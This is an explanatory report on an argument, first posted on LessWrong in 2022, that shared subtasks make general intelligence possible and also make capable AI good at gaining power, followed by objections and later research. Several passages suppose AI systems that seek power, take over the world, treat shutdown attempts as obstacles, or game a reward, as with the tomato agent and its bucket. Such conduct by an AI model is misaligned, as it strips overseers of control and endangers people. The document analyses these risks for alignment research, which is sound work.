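# The argument that instrumental convergence makes general intelligence possible

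## The argument and the ideas it uses

The argument that instrumental convergence makes general intelligence possible belongs to the theory of AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled set it out in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, posted on 11 November 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI. tailcalled argues that one mind can serve many goals only because different goals share subtasks, and that these shared subtasks also lead agents with quite different goals to seek power. tailcalled concludes that people should direct the power-seeking of AI systems rather than try to eliminate it, because eliminating it would also remove what makes the systems useful. The post does not make the stronger claim that every capable AI will want power.

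The post takes about four minutes to read, and tailcalled wrote it for readers who already knew the basic case for worrying about AI. Most of the background readers need goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Final goals and the means to them

An agent, here, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an animal or a program. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two theses about final goals in artificial agents.

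One idea the argument uses is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom or decency. A highly intelligent machine could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which agents are possible, not how hard it would be to build one with a given goal.

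Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, gives a reason to expect some predictable behaviour from an unknown agent, even if its final goal could be anything. Some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent has a reason to survive because it can then keep working on its goal, and a reason to preserve its final goals because a future self with different goals would work for those instead. The other three help with most things. The pi calculator therefore has reason to pursue all five, though it values none of them for its own sake. Even a machine whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources after making them, in order to keep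 checking its count, provided it had no better use for the resources.

The phrase "a wide range of situations" restricts the thesis, and Bostrom describes several exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence. The larva of the sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has found a suitable rock and cemented itself there. An agent that lacks cheap technology, or whose rivals have already taken everything worth having, may gain too little from collecting resources to justify the effort. Bostrom also disliked the word "drives", which Stephen Omohundro had used in two earlier papers on the same idea. The thesis is about the kind of reason people have for filing a tax return, which they do without any inner urge because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

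### Why one mind can do many things

The post starts with the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. To make this seem less absurd, tailcalled gives the example of an arithmetic test with questions like 2+2 and 3×2. A program that works out each answer gets full marks. But "every possible problem" also includes a test that takes away a point for each correct answer, and on that test the same program gets the lowest possible score. Its average across the two tests is zero.

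A smaller, invented example shows the mechanism. A quiz with two yes/no questions has four possible answer keys: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. If the first answer turns out to be yes, two keys remain. They disagree about the second question, so any rule for guessing it is right for one key and wrong for the other. Likewise, when nineteen answers to a twenty-question quiz are known, two keys remain, and they disagree about the twentieth. If all keys count equally, experience with earlier questions therefore doesn't improve guesses about later ones.

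Now suppose the two answers agree 90% of the time. "Repeat the first answer" is then right 90% of the time, and "give the opposite answer" is right 10% of the time. The rules are the same as before, but one is now much better than the other because the keys no longer count equally.

The real world is like the lopsided quiz. People meet far more situations where correct arithmetic helps than where it hurts, and nobody faces all conceivable tasks equally often. tailcalled uses "common subtask" for a problem that must be solved to reach many different goals. Without correlations between subtasks, no algorithm would be generally useful, and if every goal needed its own algorithm, general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense. On this view, a general intelligence is a collection of methods for solving common subtasks.

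Another invented example shows how much work shared subtasks save. Ten goals each break down into five subtasks. If the goals have no subtasks in common, an agent needs 50 solutions to be able to reach all ten. If four of the five subtasks are common to every goal, it needs only 14, four for the shared subtasks and one more for each goal. An eleventh goal with the same four subtasks then requires one new solution instead of five, which is roughly what people mean by learning quickly.

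The theorem shows only that some regularity must hold if any method is to beat any other. It doesn't specify the regularity, which Logan Zoellner, commenting under the post, thought was the simplicity of the universe. The count of 14 is the same whether the four common subtasks are reading, arithmetic, memory and planning, or four ways of getting rich, so the argument so far has nothing to do with power.

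### Power as a common subtask

Power here is the means to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including money, resources, influence and continued operation. Many plans require money, equipment or other people's cooperation, and nearly all require the planner to keep operating. Getting and keeping power is therefore a common subtask. tailcalled infers that just about any highly capable system "is going to be good at getting power".

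Someone can be good at something without doing it, as a locksmith is good at getting into other people's houses but mostly stays out of them. Power-seeking, which is acting to gain or keep power, requires the skill, but also goals and a situation that make power worth the effort. Bostrom's thesis, with the restrictions already described, is about whether an agent's goals and situation make power worth seeking. The inference in the post is about competence, and is the safer claim.

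Later formal work suggests some care about the further matter. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, put instrumental convergence and power-seeking into the terms of decision theory and found at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But the claim might not predict very much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. (Does a seat in parliament carry more power than a large fortune? It rather depends on what one wants done.)

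At this point the post also extends the term "instrumental convergence", which usually concerns goals, to algorithms. tailcalled's examples are convolutions (sliding one small filter across an image) and the multiplication of big matrices, the large tables of numbers on which neural networks do most of their computing. These algorithms are instrumentally convergent in the extended sense because they are useful for many purposes. To distinguish the two senses, this report uses its own terms. "Wide convergence" covers any broadly useful method of thinking, while "narrow convergence" covers only gaining and keeping power.

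The extension was no major shift for tailcalled, since people already count intelligence and computation among the convergent goals, "so why not algorithms too?" Bostrom's own list partly supports this, because it includes better thinking and his discussion of technology mentions more efficient algorithms. But a network can multiply matrices without pursuing anything, unlike an agent that tries to get more computers.

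Two days before the post appeared, another LessWrong user, Ulisse Mini, published notes on ways to use instrumental convergence in alignment. A commenter there stated tailcalled's thesis that instrumental convergence makes general intelligence possible, because if no behaviours or ways of thinking were broadly useful, any intelligence would have to specialise in a single goal. Mini would not have called this instrumental convergence of goals, and compared it to a "Bayesian bowl" into which all intelligent agents slide, meaning that they all come to reason approximately as probability theory prescribes. The commenter answered that the point also covered logic and the designs of neural networks. Mini agreed but thought that most of these had a Bayesian reading anyway, and that the convergence of goals was the more certain of the two phenomena.

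That short exchange matters because, if Mini is right that wide and narrow convergence are two separate phenomena, evidence for wide convergence (for example, that all good image recognisers end up with similar filters) is not by itself evidence for narrow convergence. The post would then need an argument connecting the two.

### What people want from an AI

According to tailcalled, the link is usefulness. An algorithm for a common task can be used many times, while one for a one-off task is useful at most once. An image classifier, for example, is worth having only if it works on more than one particular image. So the people who build and buy AI systems are looking for solutions to common subtasks, whether or not they think of it this way.

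The same holds for power. An AI that can earn money on its own seems much more useful than one that can't, and earning money is a way of gaining power. The post also gives the example of social manipulation, and suggests that the Chinese police state would probably very much like an AI that could break up rebellious social networks. "Useful" therefore means useful to whoever runs the system, and not necessarily to anyone else.

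However, only the money-earner example supports the conclusion about power, and only for jobs in which gaining power is part of the job. tailcalled does not say how large a share of useful work that is. The image classifier solves a common subtask without seeking power, and if all useful systems were like it, people could have the usefulness without the danger. tailcalled writes that people want AIs to pursue instrumentally convergent goals, but this is true of classifiers only if "pursue" is read so broadly that it means almost nothing.

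### Many tricks in place of one formula

Capabilities research is the work of making AI systems able to do more, and in tailcalled's account it amounts to a hunt for methods that handle common subtasks. One could imagine a shorter route. There is a formula for the ideal agent, which the post gives in rough form:

π = argmaxₚ E[u | do(p)]

Here p is a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and u is a score for how well things turn out according to the agent's goal. The expression do(p) means adopting the policy, as opposed to learning that somebody has adopted it. The difference matters because seeing open umbrellas is evidence of rain, even though opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain. E is the expected value, which is the average of u over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Of all the policies the agent could adopt, argmax selects the one with the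 highest expected value, and π is that policy.

This advice is hard to fault, but no machine can follow it because there are far too many policies to search. With ten possible actions at each of twenty moves, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about three thousand years. Searching all the policies would take even longer, since a policy must also specify a response to everything the agent might observe along the way. To score even one policy exactly, the agent would have to average over every way the world might respond to it.

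So an agent has to break the problem into manageable pieces, which it can do only by exploiting many details of how the world happens to be. This is why tailcalled doubts that intelligence has a simple core, and expects complicated algorithms that experience or evolution has distilled from common tasks, "a form of innate wisdom". The examples are from machine learning in 2022. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, work well because of the way light interacts with objects. Training on huge amounts of data scraped from the internet works because what people put online correlates with the rest of reality.

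Imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what people do or write, works partly because people face the same common subtasks and have already solved many of them. The post also cites Aumann's agreement theorem, according to which rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and their opinions are common knowledge between them. The post does not explain the connection, but presumably the idea is that a competent person's actions are evidence about what works, so a learner should move towards them.

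None of these methods is a way of gaining power. They are wide convergence, all of them.

The post also considers a fully general learner that works out all the tricks without further help from human researchers. tailcalled sees no contradiction with the theory, because figuring out generally useful tricks is itself a generally useful subtask. But the theory may then fit too many outcomes, since it is consistent both with researchers accumulating a thousand little tricks and with their finding one learner that makes this unnecessary. The more substantive claim is that even if there is no simple core to find, research will still arrive at general intelligence by accumulating tricks.

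### Search over consequences

One of these methods is more general than most. Problems keep arising that an agent can observe, model and analyse, and then search for solutions to. The post calls this procedure consequentialism, which in this debate means choosing actions by searching over their predicted results and is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. The method works for almost any problem, as long as the agent's model of the world is accurate enough.

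AI researchers were already building general forms of search in 2022 through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outputs or actions that score well. tailcalled considered most of the search in those systems naive, because it tries lots of things and does more of what seems to work. Efficient search reasons about abstract constraints before it looks at particular plans. For example, someone planning a trip from London to Sydney can start from the fact that there is an ocean in the way, so the trip will take a ship or a plane. This rules out all the walking routes at once, without going through every possible sequence of left and right turns.

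This seems to be the step that joins wide convergence to narrow, though the post does not present it as such. A filter for recognising edges will never find that money is useful. A system that predicts the results of its actions and picks the actions with the best results will discover this whenever it is true and the model is good enough to show it, even if nobody gave the system a desire for money. Bostrom similarly says that a more intelligent agent is likelier to recognise the instrumental reasons that really apply to it. If search over consequences is as useful as tailcalled thinks, then general systems will tend to contain it, and so will tend to be able to discover that power is a useful means. Tailcalled argues from usefulness that there are good reasons to expect consequentialism to be pervasive. This is a forecast about the systems people will build and falls well short of a proof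 about all possible systems.

### Direct the power or abolish it

The practical conclusion follows from putting usefulness and power together. According to tailcalled, the trouble is not that nobody knows how to prevent power-seeking, because people want power-seeking. They want the AI that earns money. What nobody knows is "how to direct the power towards what we want" without side effects that nobody wants. An alignment programme that set out to remove instrumental convergence altogether would, if it succeeded, leave a system that could not do much for anyone. (Erik Jenner, who agreed with most of the post, thought that limiting the amount of power-seeking was still worth attempting.)

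Several readers liked the argument more than the term "power-seeking". The commenter jacob_cannell suggested "optionality-seeking" as a less loaded term, and pointed out that someone who spends money on keeping up friendships gains future options, such as invitations, support and business opportunities, but isn't what anyone pictures as a power-seeker. Another commenter, leogao, agreed that the term was unfortunate but preferred "consequentialist" or "goal seeking". JakubK observed that some people reserve "power-seeking" for sinister cases, such as hacking into a data centre. A reader who has those cases in mind will misread "we want power-seeking", which is mostly about running a business, as a joke or an admission of bad intent.

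The strongest endorsement came from leogao, who went further than the post and argued that artificial general intelligence is dangerous for exactly the same reason that it is useful. In leogao's view, the behaviour people want and the behaviour they fear come from the same kind of cognition, so engineers can't remove the danger by isolating one faulty module or one kind of failure. For leogao, this is a large part of why alignment is hard, and it is why approaches that try to avoid instrumental convergence are unlikely to succeed.

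The five steps don't fully support the word "exactly". They make a good case that useful systems share methods, and that a system that is good at searching over consequences will be able to find ways to gain power. But they don't show that every useful method brings that ability, and the image classifier is an example of one that doesn't. leogao partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that some alignment work might avoid the problem by relying on less general systems, which have turned out to be surprisingly effective and which capabilities research was mostly advancing at the time. But this would depend on many specific assumptions, and leogao would not bet on it.

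## Objections to the argument and the replies

The argument's first step, that common subtasks make general intelligence possible, could be wrong. Logan Zoellner suggested that simplicity makes it possible instead. If something other than common subtasks is responsible, the argument needs another reason to link intelligence with power-seeking.

### Simplicity or common subtasks

According to Zoellner, the no-free-lunch theorem applies only at maximum entropy, in a world so disordered that no pattern is more likely than any other. Our universe is more orderly, and simple hypotheses do well in it. Zoellner's model of general intelligence was AIXI, an idealised agent that favours simple hypotheses. Zoellner chose two tasks with no common subgoals as a test case, winning at Go and factoring large integers. A program that does both on an abstract computer has no resources to acquire, so instrumental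 convergence seems irrelevant. Zoellner still expected a program that assumes simplicity to beat one that samples every possible algorithm and keeps the best performer.

tailcalled replied that "maximum entropy" is mostly another way of saying that there are no common tasks. Games of Go share a great deal. They all start from the same empty 19×19 board, patterns such as "ladders" recur in many positions, and simple rules settle who has won. None of this helps with factoring, so the theory predicts that people will use different algorithms for the two tasks, and they do. Both need computing power, which is a common subgoal of a sort. tailcalled also thought AIXI would lose to a program that worked out which of the two tasks it was facing and then ran either a Go player or a factoriser.

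That last program poses a problem for tailcalled's theory, because it is competent at two tasks that have almost nothing in common. With a chess engine, a tax calculator and 96 other solvers added, it would be competent at a hundred. So a mind can serve many goals without common subtasks, though it needs a separate solution for each. But the expanded program would be no help with a 101st task. Tailcalled's claim is false if "general" means having many skills, but it looks much more plausible if "general" means coping with tasks that nobody prepared the system for, because whatever helps with a new task has to be something the system already had.

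That something could also be a bias towards simple answers, not only a solved subtask, and Zoellner has formal support for this reply. Suppose that the first nineteen answers in the twenty-question quiz were all yes. The theorem gives equal weight to the two remaining keys, "twenty yeses" and "nineteen yeses and a no". Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, instead give more weight to answers that a short computer program can produce, and each extra bit of program halves the weight. If the key with the "no" needs five more bits, it gets 1/32 of the weight of the other, and "yes" becomes a very good guess for the last question.

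Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under this weighting, some algorithm beats chance at sorting things into two classes, but they call the result "extremely weak". The algorithm in their proof gets its advantage from one special case, in which every example so far has had the same label. The proof doesn't cover agents like AIXI, whose actions affect what they observe next, and no computer can calculate the weights exactly. Lattimore and Hutter also point to some uneven weightings under which all algorithms still do equally well, so Zoellner was not quite right that the theorem needs maximum entropy.

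Experiments also support the idea of a general bias towards simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised on these tables, which have no spatial structure. It's hard to name a subtask that recognising a cat shares with predicting a late flight. The networks seem to carry over a preference for simple patterns. One could call "find a simple pattern" a common subtask, but then the views of Zoellner and tailcalled would differ only in wording.

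Goldblum and colleagues also make the program with a hundred solvers seem more reasonable. They found that a system can choose among many learning methods by testing each on held-out data, and that it loses little by having so many options. However, their specialists can learn from new data, unlike a solver that can only factor numbers.

A theorem from Google DeepMind comes closer to naming a common subtask that no capable agent can avoid. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a finite world that it can fully observe. It can pursue chains of up to n subgoals, and its success rate on each chain is at least (1−δ) times that of the best possible agent. From its choices alone, an outsider can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

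√[ 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ]

An agent's choices between either-or goals can be used to estimate the probabilities of events in its world. For example, if it would rather bet that a door will open at least six times in ten than five times or fewer, that is evidence that the door opens more often than not. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a flawless agent (δ = 0) that handles chains of 51 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The agent's behaviour must therefore encode a predictive model of its world, whatever its design. The exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, which can be optimal without such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to worlds that the agent can only partly observe.

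This result supports wide convergence better than anything in the post, since it makes prediction a subtask of every long-range goal. But Richens and colleagues prove only that the model exists, and they say they can't tell whether the agent uses it to plan.

Zoellner could be right about the root of intelligence, and most of the rest of the argument would still hold. In a simple world the same problems keep recurring, so simplicity may be why there are common subtasks. But Zoellner's abstract computer has many useful methods and nothing to acquire, so any argument about power has to be based on the world the agent acts in and its goals there.

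### Being able to gain power and trying to

Even if capable systems share methods that make them good at gaining power, it does not follow that they will try to gain it, or that they will try hard enough to ruin everyone else. A shopkeeper who opens a second branch is seeking a little power, and nobody objects, but hardly anyone attempts permanent control of humanity.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people tend to run together:

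- Goal Realization: some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals won't necessarily sacrifice the others for one of them. So the first claim can be true while the second is false, and the third needs a much stronger argument than either.

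The usual argument for the third claim is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is not enough. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would pose little threat. The argument works only if the systems barely mind disempowering people, or want something else so badly that it outweighs the harm.

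Simple systems do go wrong. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad doubts that errors of this kind become catastrophic in systems that understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is decent evidence that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could carry the plan out.

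Thorstad's objection leaves most of the post's argument intact, because tailcalled makes a claim about skill at gaining power and adds that customers want some systems to use that skill. An AI assigned to earn money will pursue money because that is its job, regardless of whether an arbitrary agent would. The objection does count against reading the post as an argument for expecting catastrophe.

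Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, challenges Goal Pursuit more directly by asking what a superintelligence called Sia would do if the value she places on each possible world were random. He assumes that every world has the same expected value and that the value she places on one gives no information about the value she places on the others. For any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second.

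With more options, some of Sia's preferences become predictable. She leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires (in many decisions), and towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered one prize a day from a series of ten, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. The bias towards having more choices later can even favour risking death. If a safe option ends the game, but surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, Sia leans towards the roulette.

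A fair reply is that Gallow's models contain no actions like getting richer or building better tools, which are useful because they give the agent more control later. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of ten outcomes, and nine of them require money. Each complete plan is as likely as any other to be the best, as Gallow's result requires, but there is a 90% chance that the best plan starts with getting money.

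Gallow's theorems cover decisions of this kind, and his third bias partly explains the example. He can add that plans that depend on new technology are often less predictable, which counts against them. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger in a realistic case, and Gallow knows of no natural way to average over all the decisions an agent might face.

His result also resembles the no-free-lunch theorem. For every set of desires that favours an act, a mirror-image set disfavours it, just as the backwards arithmetic test mirrors the ordinary one. tailcalled answered the theorem by arguing that real tasks are not spread evenly over the possible ones. The same answer works here, because companies don't choose an AI's goals at random. But it also means that counting possible desires can't establish power-seeking, and that one has to find out which goals real training produces.

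Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher who posts as So8res, argues more directly from skill to pursuit in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (So8res, 2023). He starts from two observations about the AI of the time. It was poor at long tasks such as large, novel engineering projects, and it didn't seem to want much. Soares considers these more or less the same fact. Long plans keep running into unexpected obstacles, so a system that succeeds anyway must keep returning to its target after every setback. This is all that "wanting" means in the behaviourist sense, and it implies nothing about feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

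Soares adds, with less argument, that the system's goals may differ from the ones its trainers intended. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. A system that has become very good at getting around obstacles may then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The first part of this is persuasive, perhaps because it is close to true by definition. It also fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues, in which the need for a model of the world comes from long-range goals. But the persistence need not be in the AI model itself. After each setback, ordinary software could prompt a language model for a way to reach the target from there. The combined system keeps returning to its target, and so wants it in Soares's sense, while the language model only responds to a series of prompts. People could inspect or change the target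 between prompts, which makes this sort of wanting much less alarming.

A later review of Soares's post suggested other ways his conclusion could fail. A system might also want to act with integrity, and might want that more, which is essentially Thorstad's point about the bank. Its wants might not extend to turning on its operators. People might also decline to build systems that carry out long projects on their own. Soares therefore has a good case that competence at long tasks brings pursuit of some target, but Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires that target to override everything else the system cares about.

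### Limiting power-seeking or directing it

Erik Jenner and tailcalled also disagreed about how much power a system pursues. Jenner agreed that useful AI needs some power-seeking, and observed that a rock seeks none. Building working nanotechnology, for example, takes experiments and simulations, which require physical resources and computers. But an AI that looked only for the plan most likely to succeed might go much further and kill all humans so that nobody could interfere, or turn the whole earth into computers.

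Suppose using a well-equipped laboratory gives a system a 95% chance of producing the nanotechnology, and taking over the world gives it a 99% chance. A system that maximises the chance of success would take over the world, but the people who wanted the nanotechnology would gladly accept the lower chance. They would also want any attempt to shut the system down to succeed. So people can want a system to seek some power without wanting it to seek unlimited power. Jenner favoured working both on aligning powerful systems and on getting the same tasks done with systems that seek less power, since nobody knew how tractable either approach was.

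tailcalled did not totally disagree, and made two points in reply. One was that "limiting power-seeking" is a poor way to think about a solution, because it is defined as the absence of something people often want. It would be better to understand which kinds of power-seeking to limit. The other concerned corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. A corrigible AI could accumulate resources and build powerful infrastructure, provided that it voluntarily refrained from using them against the people it answers to.

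The first reply concedes most of Jenner's point, because it still limits some kinds of power-seeking. The second is right about what corrigibility means, but it relies heavily on the AI's restraint. An outsider can count a system's servers and check its bank balances much more easily than they can check what it would refuse to do with them. If the restraint fails, the damage depends on how much power the system has already collected. Jenner's objection therefore holds against any reading of the post on which the amount of power doesn't matter.

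The commenter jacob_cannell wanted to put instrumental convergence to use. If it applies to humans as well, then people with very different values all benefit from having more power, and an AI could serve their long-term values without knowing what they are. It would only have to maximise people's empowerment. jacob_cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, had already set out the proposal at length. The measure itself comes from Klyubin and colleagues (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, who defined empowerment as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. In simplified notation:

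C(s) = maxₚ I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is the agent's next sequence of actions and S′ is the state that follows. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing A would reveal about S′. The maximum is over p, a rule for how often to choose each sequence. If an agent can reliably reach any of four states, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a locked room where nothing the agent does makes any difference, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. It is also 0 if someone else moves the agent among four rooms at random regardless of what it does, because empowerment measures only the agent's own influence.

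*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a reason to think that the measure tracks usefulness. If rewards are spread evenly over states, an agent's empowerment (in a variant that uses its actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum) sets a lower bound on its average reward. But this again assumes an even spread, and real people care far more about some states than others. The formula gives 2 bits both for a choice of four careers and for a choice of four identical parking spaces. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects on similar grounds that this kind of measure has no clear connection with the ability to attain goals. It also objects that the measure ignores the limits of human reasoning. jacob_cannell had noticed a version of this second problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency,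 so a naive reading of the formula counts you as rich even if you could never work out the sequence.

jacob_cannell stated other caveats openly. Short-term pleasures need separate treatment, because an AI that cared only about long-term empowerment would always have people save and never spend. It is also unclear whom to empower, since people care about each other and individual brains may be the wrong unit. And an altruistic AI would begin by gathering power for itself, just as a selfish one would, so people might find it very hard to tell the two apart.

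In the comments under the essay, one critic asked how anyone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible, and worried that an AI might brainwash people into wanting more power. jacob_cannell thought it would be easier for a superhuman AI to make the money for people than to brainwash them. That reply answers the worry about efficiency, but it doesn't explain why the formula should count brainwashing as a loss. leogao endorsed the rest of tailcalled's argument but leaned against using convergence for alignment in this way, and put off commenting in detail until after reading the proposal properly.

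Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later tried the idea on a small scale in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained coding assistants to write the predictable next stretch of a program and then stop where the programmer would have a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This shows that handing back control at the right moment helps people, but it hardly tests the claim about long-term values, which jacob_cannell's argument depends on.

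*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested the question of whom to empower more directly, using small grid worlds that contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant was trained to increase the user's empowerment, using the variant based on actual behaviour. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, in 27% to 96% of the worlds. The assistant had no goal of harming anyone, and the bystander's loss was a side effect of helping the user.

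The people were simulated and had fixed habits, so the percentages are little guide to how often this would happen in an office. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts were the same. The result still counts against treating "empower people" as a complete answer to tailcalled's problem of directing power, because some of the power an AI gives to one person may come from another.

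## What the argument means for the orthogonality thesis

Neither tailcalled nor any commenter under the 2022 post mentions the orthogonality thesis. The post's argument is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis is about final goals and the argument is about the means of reaching them. The argument also gives a reason to believe the thesis.

When ten goals share four of their five subtasks, an agent that swaps one goal for another keeps four of its five solutions and needs only one new one. If most competence consists of shared means like these, most of it survives a change of final goal. Similarly, a student who wants to get every answer wrong on a long true/false exam has to know as much as one who wants full marks, since guessing would get about half the answers right, so you can't tell from what the students know which score they want.

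The argument partly supports the orthogonality thesis. It covers only goals that share subtasks, and it assumes that an agent can change its goal without changing the rest of its mind, which some critics deny.

The post also limits what anyone can infer from orthogonality. A capable agent's means can't vary as freely as its ends, so even if almost any goal is possible, it doesn't follow that almost any behaviour is equally likely.

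### Where the abilities come from

tailcalled turned to orthogonality seven weeks later, in *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, posted on 29 December 2022. The follow-up starts from the earlier idea that the world contains common subtasks, and adds that some process must put solutions to them into an AI. For tailcalled, whether orthogonality holds depends on which process it is.

The oldest method is programming by hand. A programmer notices a common subtask and writes an algorithm for it, using abilities much more advanced than those the program gains. But there are too many common subtasks, and many are too complicated for anyone to write out.

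Search over consequences needs less of this work. People do it all the time. For example, someone who moves a chair to sit on it would probably have left it alone if they had expected it to break. In a sense the method can't fail, because it consists of choosing whatever works, but it can be hard to know what will work. tailcalled applies the idea broadly enough to cover evolution, which is a slow and wasteful search, and gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors.

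Imitation is a shortcut, since the world already contains capable agents to copy. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, learned to continue text that people had written. That text includes statements that Berlin is the capital of Germany and sums followed by the right answers, so a system that continues it well picks up some geography and arithmetic.

A system can also learn through prediction without anyone to copy. Video of the physical world mostly doesn't show experts at work, but a system that learns to predict it builds a map of how things behave. A searcher can then use that map to predict the effects of its actions.

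Training on human ratings is harder to classify. People who rated ChatGPT's answers usually scored a suggestion by thinking about it, without carrying it out to see whether it did any harm. tailcalled therefore compares this training to programming, because in both, people use their own judgement to decide what the computer should do. If people instead choose a target and the system is scored on what happens in the world or in a simulation, they supply only the goal, and a search finds the means.

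### The bounded breakdown

tailcalled concludes that orthogonality applies straightforwardly to search but breaks down for programming and imitation. The follow-up calls this a "bounded breakdown" and credits another LessWrong user, DragonGod, with pressing the point about GPT-style training. Copying people is useful because their actions "are already optimized for promoting human values".

For example, a system that has learned to copy good cooks makes food that people like to eat. It learned its skill and its purpose together, so it may have no separate goal that someone could change from "tasty" to "poisonous". A planner with an accurate model of the kitchen and the human body does have a separate goal, so it can use the same knowledge to search for the tastiest dinner, the cheapest one or the deadliest one.

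This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which agents are possible. A system that becomes skilled by copying people tends to pick up human purposes too, but that doesn't show that an equally skilled agent with other purposes couldn't exist. It does undermine the further assumption that you can't infer anything about a system's likely goals from its abilities, since you can infer quite a lot when the system was trained by copying people.

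You may learn less from them than tailcalled's wording suggests, though. A model that learns from everything people write learns from fraudsters' emails, which are also the work of capable humans and serve the fraudsters' values rather than their victims'.

The follow-up's discussion of Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, shows another way for orthogonality to return. A language model judges answers against written principles that use words such as "harmful" and "illegal", and Anthropic trains the model on those judgements. tailcalled argues that imitating people has already taught the model to recognise descriptions of harm, and that the training uses this ability to steer the model away from harm. But a developer who reversed the judgements could use the same ability to steer the model towards harm.

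### Search at the root

tailcalled goes on to suggest that search over consequences is the root of all capabilities. There are two reasons. Every known source of ability seems either to be search or to borrow from something else that has the ability already, as an imitator borrows from people. And by the no-free-lunch theorem, ability is a matter of fit with the environment, so whatever develops an ability has to take in information about what the environment rewards. If this is right, imitation only postpones the problem of orthogonality, because the problem returns as soon as developers want abilities that nobody has yet to copy.

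The second reason is weaker than it looks because the theorem does not show that a learner must get this information by searching over the results of its actions. A network can learn to forecast storms from weather records without choosing between actions. tailcalled could answer that gradient descent, which trained the network, counts as search, but then the claim is about how the network was trained rather than what it does now.

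A commenter on the follow-up made the related objection that consequentialism uses models of the world but doesn't produce them. tailcalled mostly agreed, but made an exception for "intrinsic curiosity", in which a system gets rewards for finding places where its model fails and then learns from what it finds there.

What the argument means for orthogonality depends on whether a system does its own searching or was only produced by a search. Even if every ability comes from some search, the resulting system need not adopt that search's target as its final goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, for example, yet people use birth control. Orthogonality applies most directly to systems that do their own searching and accept a goal as an input, and the earlier post gives reasons to expect general systems to at least do their own searching.

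In 2022 tailcalled also expected imitation to have limits. A system could learn from all the best people at once and so match top performers in every field, which no single person can do, but tailcalled thought it probably couldn't develop abilities far beyond those in its examples. DragonGod disagreed, and expected that training on prediction could in principle take language models far past human level. This view has some merit, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. If an author multiplies two large primes and prints the product before the factors, a perfect predictor has to factor the product to predict the next line, which is much harder than multiplying.

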